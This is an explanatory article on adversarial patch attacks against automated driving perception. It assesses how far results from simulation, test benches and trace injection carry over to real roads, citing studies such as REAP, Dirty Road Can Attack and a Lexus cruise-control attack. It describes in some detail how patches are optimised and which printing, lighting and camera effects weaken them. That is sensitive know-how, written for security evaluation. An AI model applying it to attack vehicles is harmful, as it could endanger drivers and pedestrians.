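# Why only some adversarial patch attacks that work in simulation can be reproduced on real roads

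## Adversarial patches and the stages of vehicle testing

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one area of a scene and optimised to make a computer vision model make mistakes. In the standard example, someone puts a patterned sticker on a stop sign. A human driver still recognises the sign, but an approaching car with automated driving functions may not stop, because its object detector, the program that marks objects in each frame of the camera's video, doesn't mark the sign.

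Researchers call this a hiding attack, because a real object goes undetected. In an appearing attack, the pattern makes the system detect an object that is not there. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) describes a related case, in which the sticker makes the car's software mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign. A patch on the road surface can also mislead lane-keeping software.

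Most of the evidence about adversarial patches comes from software simulation, some from test benches with real hardware, and little from vehicles on roads. A patch that defeats a detector on a researcher's computer may not do so outdoors. Judging how likely it is to work there requires knowing how the patch was made, how the rest of the car responds to a detector's error, and what each kind of test leaves out.

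### How optimisation produces a patch

A detector is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an image into a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold, so a patch can hide a sign just by pushing the sign's score below that threshold.

Developers train a detector by computing how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusting the weights to reduce that error. To optimise a patch, researchers use the same kind of calculation but keep the weights fixed and change the patch's colours step by step to lower the detector's score. Because a real sign appears at many sizes, angles and brightness levels, they usually average the calculation over many random variations of the image, a technique called expectation over transformation.

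The resulting patch is tuned to one model and to the variations the researcher included. Optimising it normally requires access to the model's weights, which car manufacturers rarely publish. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate model, one they can access, and rely on transfer, meaning that the patch also affects a system it was not optimised on.

Hingun and colleagues describe three ways to test a finished patch. Researchers can print it, attach it to an object and film it. This is realistic but slow, so samples are small, and differences in printers, angles and distances make papers hard to compare. They can also build the scene in a simulator such as CARLA, which gives them full control over cameras and objects but is less realistic. Or they can insert the patch digitally into photographs of real streets. The REAP benchmark does this for 14,651 road signs in 8,433 photographs and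 fits the patch to each sign's angle and lighting. None of these methods requires a real car controlled by the software.

This holds even for some results labeled "physical". *Off the Rails* (2026) evaluates a "physical patch" on NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving logs, against four models that plan a car's path. On one log, the patch's attack success rate (the share of frames or runs in which an attack has its intended effect) was 100% against all four. But a random texture also scored 100% against one of the models without changing its collision rate, so the percentage means little without knowing what the researchers counted as a success.

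### From the camera to the brakes

Driving software commonly works as a chain of stages. Light passes through the camera's lens to a sensor, and an image signal processor converts the raw readings into a colour picture, correcting the colour balance, reducing noise and sometimes compressing the result. The detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in that picture. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into objects, so the car does not immediately lose a sign that the detector misses in one frame. The planner uses the tracked objects, the lane and the traffic rules to compute a path and a speed, which the controller turns into steering, throttle and brake commands.

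Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, assembled such a chain to study stop-sign patches. Their tracker used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating positions from noisy measurements. The planner came from Baidu Apollo, a full driving system, and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. They distinguish component-level success, where the detector misses the sign in a video frame, from system-level success, where the car crosses the stop line. A patch can achieve the first without the second because the tracker, planner and controller can compensate for the detector's mistakes.

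Wang and colleagues use the term "system model" for everything researchers must specify before a system-level claim about an attack makes sense: the driving software other than the attacked model, the physical vehicle, and the scenario. The vehicle's specifications include its braking distance and camera position, and the scenario's include the speed limit and the sign's position beside the lane. In their set-up, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. A patch that hides the sign only at close range acts too late if the tracker has already registered the sign from further away.

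In some cars, an end-to-end system replaces part or all of this chain with a single learned model that maps sensor data to a path or to commands. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 235 studies, points out that such systems may expose no internal boundaries at which an engineer could locate the error. Researchers testing a patch may then be able to measure only the car's behaviour.

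### The stages of testing

Developers usually start with simulation and gradually add real equipment. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 (available on EUR-Lex), define most of the stages. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the annex that contains these definitions but did not change them.

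In a software-in-the-loop (SIL) test, the driving software runs on general-purpose computers, and the vehicle, sensors and world are all simulated. In a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test, real vehicle hardware, such as a camera or an electronic control unit (one of the car's onboard computers), receives simulated inputs, and its outputs feed back into the simulation. In a vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) test, a complete real vehicle on a test bed or track responds to a partly or wholly simulated scene. In a mixed reality test, which many engineers would count as a form of VIL, the vehicle drives in a real place while software adds virtual objects to its sensor data.

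Scaled vehicles such as DonkeyCar and F1TENTH are small cars with real cameras, computers and motors. They make physical experiments cheap, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that running a physical test at this scale does not by itself show that the result carries over to a full-size car. A closed track, or proving ground, is a facility without public traffic where a real vehicle drives among dummies or among simulated road users that exist only as signals to its sensors. On a public road, the testers no longer control the traffic or the weather.

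Typical set-ups divide into real and simulated parts as follows.

| Stage | Scene | Light | Lens and sensor | Computer | Vehicle motion | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | General-purpose, with the driving software | Simulated | Simulated |
| HIL | Simulated | Simulated, or emitted by a screen | Simulated, or a real camera facing a screen | Real, if it is the hardware under test | Simulated | Simulated |
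| VIL | Partly or wholly simulated | Simulated, from a screen, or real | Real, or bypassed by injected data | Real | Real, on a test bed or track | Mostly simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects added | Real, except on the virtual objects | Real, except for the virtual objects | Real | Real | Mostly virtual |
| Scaled vehicle | Real, in miniature | Real, often indoor | Real, often simpler than a car's | Real, but not a car's | Real, at small scale | Absent or miniature |
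| Closed track | Real, staged | Real | Real | Real | Real | Dummies, staged vehicles or injected signals |
| Public road | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |

The name of a testing stage is not enough to tell which parts of an experiment were real. Lambertenghi and colleagues criticise the in-the-loop labels for the same reason, and instead classify each study by six components: scenario (the road and its conditions), actors (other road users), perception, localisation (the estimate of the car's own position), actuation (steering, braking and vehicle dynamics), and the control unit with its software. The table divides perception further because light, lens and sensor each alter a printed patch. A mixed reality test can use a real car on a real road but no printed patch, if software adds the patch to the camera's data.

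Tests can also combine real signs with a simulated car. Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs, filmed them with a phone from the driving direction, and measured how often detectors found the sign at each distance. They then applied those detection rates to a simulated car. The signs, the daylight and the camera were real, although the camera was not a vehicle's. Everything from the tracker onwards was software.

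Some platforms span several stages. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects the CARLA simulator to small laboratory vehicles and to commercial cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPENG and Luxeed, and offers SIL, HIL and VIL tests of digital attacks and adversarial camouflage. Its HIL stage includes a simulator cockpit in which a person can interrupt the driving system, similar to what the EU rules define separately as driver-in-the-loop. The three-page paper describes the platform but reports no attack success rates, so it does not show whether any patch works on those cars.

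Experiments in which everything is real are rare even outside security research. The survey covers 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 48 used only simulated content in their proposed method, and 3 used only real content. Real content includes recorded data, so fewer than 3 may have used live drives.

### Open and closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors receive next, while in an open-loop test the inputs are fixed. For example, researchers might run recorded footage of an approach to a stop sign through a detector and count the frames in which it misses the sign.

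Suppose the detector misses the sign at 40 metres. In a recording, the next frame shows whatever the original camera filmed, whether or not the software would have braked. In a closed-loop test, a car that does not brake comes nearer, so the sign grows in the image and the detector gets another, usually easier, chance. One detection may be enough to start the brakes, after which the car approaches more slowly and every later frame differs from the recording. The share of frames missed in a fixed video therefore does not measure how often the car would fail to stop. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the work of Wang and colleagues on this point as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware.

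Whether a test runs in a closed loop is independent of whether it uses physical equipment. Software-in-the-loop (SIL) tests often run in a closed loop without a physical car, while a film of a real printed sign provides only open-loop evidence, however good the camera is.

### The reality gap

Lambertenghi and colleagues define the reality gap as the difference between a simulated or synthetic object, behaviour or observation and its real-world counterpart. The gap can lie in the camera image, the behaviour of other road users, the vehicle's dynamics or the timing of its computers.

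A simulator can mislead testers by missing failures that would occur on the road, which creates false confidence, or by producing failures that do not recur there, which creates false alarms. A patch that keeps a simulated car from stopping but has no effect on a real one is a false alarm. A patch that looks harmless in simulation but works in real sunlight would create false confidence. Researchers are less likely to come across this second kind of patch, because few people print one that has already failed in simulation.

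The survey separates two directions of work on the gap. Sim2real ("simulation to real") approaches try to make something derived from simulation hold in reality. Printing a patch optimised in a simulator is one such step. Real2sim approaches use real-world information to build or calibrate the simulation, as REAP does when it takes the angle and lighting of each patch from a photographed sign. The survey counts 95 studies on sim2real, 97 on real2sim and 43 on both. Better real2sim work makes a simulated patch result more believable, but only a comparison with an independent physical test can confirm it.

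Not every discrepancy matters. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a discrepancy may change how the driving system behaves, which may then change the test's verdict. A more lifelike image may not change the car's behaviour, but a small timing error can reverse the verdict when the car is close to its braking threshold. They could not determine from their data how many studies had traced the whole chain. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported measurements from more than one of the four categories they looked for: sensor output, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

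Regulators who accept simulated tests as evidence have also had to address the gap between simulated and real results. EU rules require a manufacturer to justify why the remaining gap is acceptable for the purpose of the test. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). Under these rules, virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Both sets of requirements apply to manufacturers seeking approval, not to academic papers on patches, so readers of those papers have to assess the gap themselves.

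### The argument from simulation to road

Someone who infers from a simulated success that the attack would work on a road, and that a road test could reproduce it, relies on four premises:

1. The pattern survives printing and filming. Ink, daylight, lens, sensor and image processing all alter it, and enough has to remain at the distances and angles through which a moving car passes.
2. The resulting error changes the vehicle's behaviour. The detector has to fail for long enough, and at the right distances, for the error to get past the tracker and planner.
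3. The target car resembles the model attacked. Otherwise the patch has to transfer to software, cameras and perhaps other sensors that the researcher could not inspect.
4. Someone can run a road test that would show the effect. That takes a suitable car, a safe and lawful place, and enough repeated runs to tell the patch's influence from chance.

A simulated attack may not have been demonstrated on a real road because it fails outside the simulator (premises 1 to 3) or because nobody has been able to test it there (premise 4).

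## What counts as reproducing a simulated attack on a road

Researchers have field-tested only some of the attacks that work in simulation. They have reproduced some of these and failed to reproduce others.

Saying that only some simulated attacks can be reproduced on real roads can mean either that the others failed on the road or that nobody tested them there. Suppose researchers publish 100 simulated attacks, test five of them on a road and see four work. They have reproduced 4% of all the attacks but 80% of those they tested. Someone who hears only the 4% figure may conclude that patches rarely work outdoors, even though only one road test failed. We also can't assume that 80% of the 95 untested attacks would work, because researchers probably choose their most promising patches for road tests and may not publish the failures.

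### Sorting the published attacks

Whether an attack counts as reproduced depends on the claim. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers attached a patch printed on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed the pedestrian with a phone from inside a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the person held a blank sheet, a sensible control, and missed the person completely with the patch. This reproduced a component-level success in the field. The researchers did not test whether a car would fail to brake, because no driving software acted on the detector's output.

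*Beyond Crash* (2026) comes closer to a system-level result. The researchers programmed a physical vehicle platform to drive straight ahead and showed it a sequence of patches on a phone screen, each meant to make it turn left, turn right or carry on. The steering followed the patch on the screen, and the platform completed the sequence in both environments they tried. The test used real light, a real camera and real steering in a closed loop. This is good evidence about that platform, but the patches would still have to transfer to other vehicles.

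Published cases of a patch working in simulation and then failing on a real road are harder to find. The stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues is not one, because they simulated the car that drove up to the signs, although they filmed real printed signs outdoors. They also found that researchers had judged all earlier attacks of this type only by how often the detector missed the object in single frames, so there was no system-level result, positive or negative, to reproduce. For driving tests in general, Lambertenghi and colleagues cite experiments in which failures found in simulation transferred only partly to the corresponding physical platform, so some patches that worked in simulation have probably failed on real roads too.

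The untested group is probably the largest. It includes the "physical patch" of *Off the Rails*, which exists only in recorded driving logs. It also includes the attacks in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), a study that tested OpenPilot in simulation because road tests are slow, costly and dangerous. In simulation, OpenPilot was highly vulnerable to patches. It also sometimes braked hard only at the last moment with no patch present, and simulation alone can't show whether a real car running the same software would do that too.

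*SoK* (2022), a review of research on attacks against the AI components of automated vehicles, reports that system-level evaluation is generally lacking and attributes this partly to the difficulty of working with physical components. It calls for a shared testing infrastructure. Two system-level results are comparable only if both teams used the same scenario and the same measure of success, since braking distances, for example, differ greatly between motorways and local roads.

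### The chance of success as a chain

An attack that nobody has tested on a road may still work there. The first three of the four premises in the argument from simulation to road affect how likely it is to work. The fourth, that someone can run the test, affects only whether anyone finds out if it does.

For an attack that has already succeeded in simulation, the first three premises correspond to three events, listed here in the order in which they would happen in the car:

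- C: the camera records enough of the printed pattern.
- E: the target car's own model errs on what the camera has recorded.
- M: the error makes the vehicle carry out the wrong manoeuvre.

The attack succeeds in the field only if all three happen, so its chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(field success) = P(C) × P(E given C) × P(M given C and E)

With invented values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the product is 0.315. No factor can be greater than 1, so the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. A success rate measured for one link is therefore only an upper limit on the chance that the whole attack succeeds, and a patch that fools the detector every time may still have no chance of moving the car.

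Multiplying success rates from separate tests can give the wrong rate for the whole attack if the tests depend on the same conditions. Suppose that the camera captures a printed pattern clearly on half of all days, and that the model always errs when it does. In a separate test with an artificial error, the car swerves on half of all days. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But if the days when the car would swerve are the same days when the camera captures the pattern clearly, the attack works 50% of the time, and if they are the other days, it never works. To get the correct rate, researchers have to test each step on the actual output of the previous one.

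### The dirty road patch

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) is the best-documented attempt to test the links separately. It studies automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, using the version in OpenPilot, whose code is public. A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera image 20 times a second, and the software steers along a path midway between them. The attack uses a large grey pattern on the road that resembles dirt and makes the network output lane lines that bend to one side.

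A success rate per frame would mean very little for this attack, because OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering angle can change. Even if one bad frame makes the software ask for a 90° turn, the angle changes by at most 1.25° before the next frame, which moves a car at 45 mph sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The researchers calculate that the car has to move 28.5 centimetres to leave its lane on a local road and 73.5 centimetres on a highway. The network must therefore keep making errors from frame to frame, while the car's movement changes the network's view of the patch.

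Sato and colleagues first inserted patches digitally into 40 ten-second clips of recorded drives, trying to steer the car left once and right once in each. They used a simple model of the car's motion to work out how each later frame would look from the car's new position. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for the average driver's reaction time. At least 97.5% of the 80 attacks succeeded. Three later tests used a full simulator, a printed patch and a real car.

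For the software simulation, the team connected OpenPilot to LGSVL, a driving simulator with its own physics engine, and built two scenarios. On the highway, the simulated car drove at 65 mph with a concrete barrier to its left. On the local road, it drove at 45 mph with a truck in the opposite lane. Each scenario used 18 starting positions, combining two distances from the patch with nine positions across the lane. The car hit the barrier or the truck in every attacked run, and without the patch it never strayed more than about two centimetres. The description of the set-up implies 180 runs per scenario while the results table lists 100, but the attack's success rate is 100% either way.

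The attack succeeded every time from 18 starting positions, so it did not depend on where the car started. Each scenario used one road and one patch, so the result doesn't measure how often the attack would work on other roads. The simulation also left out the computer's timing. LGSVL could not produce images fast enough for OpenPilot's control loop, so the researchers switched off the loop's timer and ran the software frame by frame.

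To test the printed patch, the researchers built a paper road at 1:12 scale, laid the patch on it and pointed OpenPilot's dashcam at the scene from a tripod. The software requested a steering angle of 0.9° to the right without the patch and 24.5° to the left with it, close to the 23.4° computed when they designed the pattern. Under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux, the requested angle stayed between about 20° and 25° to the left, and it changed little across 45 camera positions. The brightest condition corresponds to midday under cloud, and direct sunlight is roughly a hundred times brighter.

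The camera never moved during a measurement, so this was an open-loop test of what the software would have asked for.

The team then installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 mph along a rarely used dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all 10 attacked runs, five times with its front and five with its side. It never touched them in 10 normal runs. The Camry's forward collision warning sounded in five of the attacked runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. OpenPilot's lane departure warning did not sound because it relies on the lane detection that the attack had corrupted.

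This difference is far too large to be due to chance, but 10 collisions in 10 trials is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying collision rate extends down to about 69%. The lack of braking is harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues consulted the vehicle's manual and suggest that Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. It might have responded differently to a truck than to cardboard boxes at the side of the lane.

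### What trace injection leaves out

The Camry test replayed a simulated attack in a real car, on a road with no patch. The researchers first recorded the lane detector's output during an attack in the simulator at the same speed. They then modified the car's OpenPilot software to steer by this recording instead of the lane lines the network was detecting from the camera.

This technique, called attack trace injection, does not test anything upstream of the injection point. Here that excluded the pattern, the light, the lens, the sensor and the neural network. Everything downstream was real, including the steering controller, the tyres and the Camry's own safety features.

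The recording was also fixed in advance. Steering control was closed-loop, since the controller responded to the car's actual speed and steering angle, but lane detection was open-loop because the false lane lines did not change with the car's position. If a car drifted across a real patch, its camera would capture the pattern from a new angle in each frame, which might increase or reduce the error.

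Sato and colleagues made this choice because they thought the miniature scene had already validated the step from printed patch to lane detector, and because fixing a patch to the road would have meant closing the road to other drivers. In *WIP*, a 2021 workshop report on the same car test, Sato, Shen and colleagues add that trace injection is common practice in evaluating physical attacks on computer-controlled machines. They had no access to a private track for a complete test, and they could not run one at a slower, safer speed because OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph. They acknowledge a gap between their tests and a real attack.

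### What the three tests establish together

The miniature scene is evidence for the first two factors of the product. A printed pattern, seen through the camera that OpenPilot uses, still bent the detected lane about as much as the researchers had computed. The Camry runs are evidence for the last factor, but they measure only how the car responds to an error produced by the simulator. All the links operated together only in the simulator, where they were all software.

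The published tests lack a run in which a car with OpenPilot engaged drives over a full-size printed patch, films it with its own camera, and steers according to the resulting error. A plain patch without the pattern would serve as the control. In the tests that were run, no data from the printed patch reached the moving car. The team could have narrowed this gap without putting a car on a collision course by recording the lane detector's output as a camera moved past the printed patch, then injecting that recording into the Camry. The test would still have been open-loop, since the car's steering would not have changed what the camera saw, but the car would have responded to an error caused by a physical pattern.

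The tests also involved different patches. The patch in the simulator was 70 metres long, while the miniature one represented a patch 12 metres long. On the recorded drives, 36-metre patches succeeded in every scenario, but 12-metre patches succeeded in only 66%. The simulator also ran an older version of OpenPilot than most of the tests on recorded drives, and a patch optimised on one version worked against other versions only 63% of the time on average. The print result and the collision result therefore come from different attacks.

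The lack of motion in the test is another reason for caution, because OpenPilot's network carries information over from one frame to the next. A camera on a tripod gives the network the same view in every frame, whereas a car at 28 mph moves about 60 centimetres between frames. The error may therefore have had more time to build up in the static test than it would in a moving car. However, the digital tests give some reason to expect the attack to work on a moving car. On the recorded drives, at least 95% of attacks still succeeded when the car was on average a metre away from the path for which the researchers had computed the patch.

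A full-size patch might well work, then, but the complete attack belongs in the untested group, even though parts of it have passed physical tests. Short summaries can easily omit this distinction. For example, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* credits Sato and colleagues with demonstrating that road patches can make a car leave its lane within the driver's reaction time. They showed this on recorded drives and in a simulator, but no car drove over such a patch in their experiments.

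### A digital patch in a real car

A later study, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used a real car and injected the attack one processing stage earlier. It targeted OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Malicious software alters the camera's images before the neural network receives them. It adds a faint pattern to the part of the image that shows the vehicle ahead, so the network overestimates the distance and the car speeds up.

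In the CARLA simulator, without any safety features, this attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs, while random patterns caused one in 0.7%. When the researchers added a simulated driver, limits on the control commands, and automatic emergency braking with its own unaffected camera, the success rate fell to 48.7%. With the braking disabled, or fed by the same altered images, it was 82.6%. When the simulated driver was assumed to react to very slight changes in the displayed image, the rate dropped to 20.4% and, at the most sensitive setting, to zero. These rates all describe the same method of attack, so a success rate for the last link is meaningful only if the researcher states which safety features and what kind of driver the car has.

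Zhou and colleagues then installed OpenPilot in a 2020 Lexus NX. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 metres behind another car, the altered images shifted the distance estimate by 16.2 metres on average. On the road, they ran two copies of the network at once. One received clean images and drove the car, while the other received the altered images but did not control the car. The second copy overestimated the distance by 15.3 metres on average. This is safe and uses live images from a moving car, but it is an open-loop test because the car never acts on the error.

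For the collision test, Zhou and colleagues built a mock car from plastic pipe, attached a photograph of a car's rear to it and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres with its cruise speed set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it slowed down and followed the mock car at about 5 mph. Under attack, it kept going and hit the mock car, although the collision warning came on 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact. They do not report how many runs they made, so the result shows that such a collision can happen but gives no success rate to compare with the Camry's 10 out of 10.

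The mock car may also have made the attack easier. Plastic pipe reflects radar much more weakly than a metal car body, so any radar check on the camera's distance estimate had a weaker signal to use. In the researchers' simulations, adding radar data reduced the error in the distance estimate but didn't prevent the collision. They didn't repeat that comparison on the road with a real lead vehicle. They also caution that production cars may have further safety checks that would limit the attack.

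The Lexus test connects more steps of the attack than the Camry test. The network computed its error live from images a real camera took in real light. As the car approached the mock vehicle, the software adjusted the pattern to the new view, so the test was closed-loop. This comes close to a full reproduction for an attacker who has already compromised the car's software.

The Lexus result is much weaker evidence about printed or displayed adversarial patches, even though Zhou and colleagues call their pattern a patch. The pattern was never printed, exposed to daylight or filmed through a lens. In the simulations, it changed no pixel by more than about 1.5% of the brightness range, and a camera would probably not pick up a print that faint. The software also recomputed the pattern continually as the view changed, which is impossible with ink on paper. The result therefore leaves P(C), the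 first factor of the product, unknown.

The table shows which links were physical in each test. The last column refers to the collision test with the mock car.

| Link | Road patch: simulator | Road patch: miniature scene | Road patch: Camry | Cruise control: Lexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Simulated | Physical, printed at 1:12 scale | Absent | Digital, added to camera images |
| Light, lens and sensor | Simulated | Physical, indoors | Physical, but bypassed by the injected trace | Physical, except for the pattern |
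| Model's error | Computed from simulated images | Computed from images of the printed patch | Replayed from the simulator | Computed live from altered images |
| Steering or speed control and vehicle motion | Simulated | Absent, camera on a tripod | Physical | Physical |
| Obstacle | Simulated barrier or truck | Absent | Physical, cardboard boxes | Physical, mock car |
| Effect of the car's motion on the model's error | Simulated | Absent | Absent, trace fixed in advance | Present, with a digital pattern |

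## From a digital pattern to what the car's camera records

The argument that an attack will carry over from simulation to the road first assumes that the pattern survives printing and filming. P(C) is the probability that the camera records enough of the printed pattern to make some model err. Researchers cannot observe C directly, because it is defined by its effect on a model. They print a patch, film it, run a model on the images and count the errors, which gives an estimate of P(C) × P(E given C), where E is an error by the tested model. They can separate the two factors only if they test the same model on which they optimised the patch, and if the patch nearly always works on that model digitally. Most of the patch's failures in the physical test must then come from printing and filming.

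### Ink, surface and light

A printer cannot reproduce every colour in the patch's file. Inks absorb light, whereas a screen emits it, so the most saturated colours on a screen come out duller on paper. Researchers often allow for this by adding a non-printability score to the optimisation, which penalises colours more the further they are from those a printer can produce. A glossy sheet also reflects the sky at some angles, and the glare covers part of the pattern. Outdoors, ink fades and the sheet collects dirt and creases.

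Daylight then changes the brightness and contrast of what is left of the pattern. Hingun and colleagues approximate this with the formula αP + β, where P is the value of a pixel in the patch, α sets the contrast and β sets the brightness. They estimate α and β from the real sign in each photograph. If α is 0.4, two colours that differ by 100 brightness levels in the file differ by only 40 in the image. Each sign has a single α and β, so the formula cannot represent a shadow that covers only part of the patch.

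### Angle, distance and pixel count

In the pinhole model of a camera, all light passes in straight lines through one point. An object of width W at distance Z, facing the camera, then has a width in the image of

w = f × W / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,200 pixels, an assumed value that corresponds to an image 1,600 pixels wide with a horizontal field of view of about 67°. A patch 25.4 cm (10 inches) wide, the smallest that Hingun and colleagues tested, then covers 1,200 × 0.254 / 10, or about 30 pixels, at 10 metres. At 20 metres it covers 15 pixels and at 40 metres 8.

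Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it. If a detector reduces the image from 1,600 to 640 pixels wide, the patch is only 3 pixels wide at 40 metres, too narrow to carry much of a pattern. Turning the patch away from the camera by an angle θ multiplies its width in the image by roughly the cosine of θ, so at 60° it appears about half as wide.

As distance increases, a pattern lying on the road loses height in the image much faster than a sign loses width. For a camera with focal length f at height h, a pattern that stretches from distance Z₁ to Z₂ has an image height of f × h × (1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂). Doubling the distance therefore cuts the image height to about a quarter. The table uses a camera 1.5 metres above the road.

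| Object | 10 m | 20 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 25.4 cm wide: width in pixels | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Same patch after the image is shrunk to 640 pixels | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Stop sign, 91 cm wide: width in pixels | 110 | 55 | 27 |
| Poster on the road, 4 m long: height in pixels | 75 | 18 | 5 |

### Losses in the camera

The car's motion and vibration smear the image while the sensor collects light for a frame. From the motion alone, a point X metres to the side of the camera's path moves f × X × v × t / Z² pixels during an exposure of t seconds at speed v. For a sign 3 metres to the side, a speed of 30 mph and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the smear is about 5 pixels at 10 metres, 1 pixel at 20 metres and less than half a pixel at 40 metres. The blur is worst at close range, where the patch covers the most pixels. On a dark road the exposure might last three times as long, so the smear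 at 10 metres would cover almost half the width of the small patch.

No lens focuses a point of light perfectly onto one pixel, so neighbouring colours in the pattern mix, and a dirty or wet windscreen mixes them further. The camera also sets its exposure for the whole scene. If the sun shines on the patch while most of the road lies in shade, the patch's lighter colours may all reach the sensor's maximum value, and no later processing can separate them.

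Each pixel on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue, so the image signal processor has to interpolate the other two. Its noise reduction can also remove the pattern's fine grain. Compression discards fine detail first and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

Such calculations indicate where losses are likely, but not how a particular detector responds to them. Few studies have measured these losses separately. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a study of printed patches seen from many viewpoints, lists print artefacts, reflectance, shadows, motion blur and sensor-specific processing among the factors its evaluation leaves out.

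### Expectation over transformation

Researchers use expectation over transformation to prepare a patch for these losses during optimisation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, write the objective as

δ* = argmax over δ of Σₓ Σₜ log p(y* | R(x, δ, t))

δ is the patch, x is a street image from the training set, and t is a transformation, in this case the patch's position on the road. The function R draws the patch into the image at that position. The detector assigns a probability p to y*, the output the researchers want, such as a vehicle where there is none. The optimiser searches for the patch with the highest total over all images and positions. Dividing the total by the number of terms gives an average, or expectation, which software usually estimates from random samples.

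The formula averages the detector's responses, so a patch with a good average can still fail completely under some transformations. It also gives no weight to transformations outside the set. Suppose pattern A fools a detector with a probability of 0.9 in sunlight and 0.1 in shade, and for pattern B the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7. These values are invented and averaged here without the logarithm. If the set contains only sunlight, the optimiser chooses A, because A's low probability in shade is not included in the average. If sunlight and shade have equal weight, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.75, so the optimiser chooses B.

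A patch may still work under a transformation that was left out of its optimisation, but only by luck. A digital test that uses the same set of transformations won't reveal the gap, because it omits the same conditions. Adding transformations can also weaken the patch in some conditions, just as pattern B is worse than A in sunlight. An optimiser that has to cover many conditions with one fixed print may produce a patch that is mediocre in all of them.

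### The missing display model

*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chahe, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect of leaving out a transformation. The researchers used two small robot cars at a model intersection. One carried a seven-inch LCD screen on its side. The other had a ZED2 camera and a planner that acted on the output of a YOLOv5 detector. The researchers designed the pattern on the screen to make the detector label a nearby traffic sign as a stop sign, so that the car with the camera would give way.

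Patches optimised without modelling the screen worked when Chahe and colleagues overlaid them digitally on recorded images, but their success rate fell to zero on the real screen. The researchers don't state how many trials this figure is based on. They plausibly attribute the drop to the digital patches being sharper and having clearer colours than those the camera recorded from the screen.

They then filmed a varied set of patch-like images on the screen and trained a small neural network to turn each original into its filmed version. During optimisation, every candidate patch passed through this network before reaching the detector. Optimised this way, a single fixed patch produced a false stop sign in 30.0% of frames for a go-straight sign, 22.1% for a turn sign and 15.2% for a pedestrian sign. Switching between three patches according to distance raised these rates to 39.9%, 27.4% and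 18.0%. Each test used about 1,000 frames, and the detector reported no false stop signs when the screen showed no patch.

Chahe and colleagues also tested printed patches, which succeeded in only 1.3% to 3.0% of frames. They had optimised these patches with a non-printability score, which keeps the colours within a printer's range but does not reproduce how a camera records the print. This may partly explain why the printed patches did worse than those shown on a screen. A screen also emits its own light, so it stays bright in shade.

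This is strong evidence that leaving out one step can remove the whole effect, at least for one screen, one camera and one detector. It also means the successful patches were tuned to that screen and camera. Test benches where a camera films a monitor have the same problem. The car carrying the camera drove itself, but it was a small robot. The percentages are the share of frames in which the detector erred.

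### Lighting in the REAP comparison

Hingun and colleagues compared a simple digital test with a more realistic one on a much larger scale. In the simple test, they pasted one standard drawing of each type of sign at random places on street photographs and rotated it by up to 15°. The realistic test, REAP, fitted the patch to each real sign's angle and lighting. Both tests grouped the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The attack success rate was the share of previously detected signs that the detector missed or mislabelled once the patch was added.

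With a 10-inch square patch, the rate fell from 73% in the simple test to 39% in the realistic one for the detector Faster R-CNN, from 89% to 39% for YOLOF, and from 57% to 28% for DINO. The gap was smaller for the largest patch, a pair of 10-by-20-inch rectangles, with rates of 96% to 100% in the simple test and 82% to 86% in the realistic one. The simple test exaggerated the rate most when the patch was small, and it also failed to predict which types of sign were most vulnerable.

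Lighting accounted for much of the gap. When the researchers switched off the lighting adjustment in the realistic test, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect. A patch pasted at full brightness onto a shaded sign has more contrast than a printed patch could have there.

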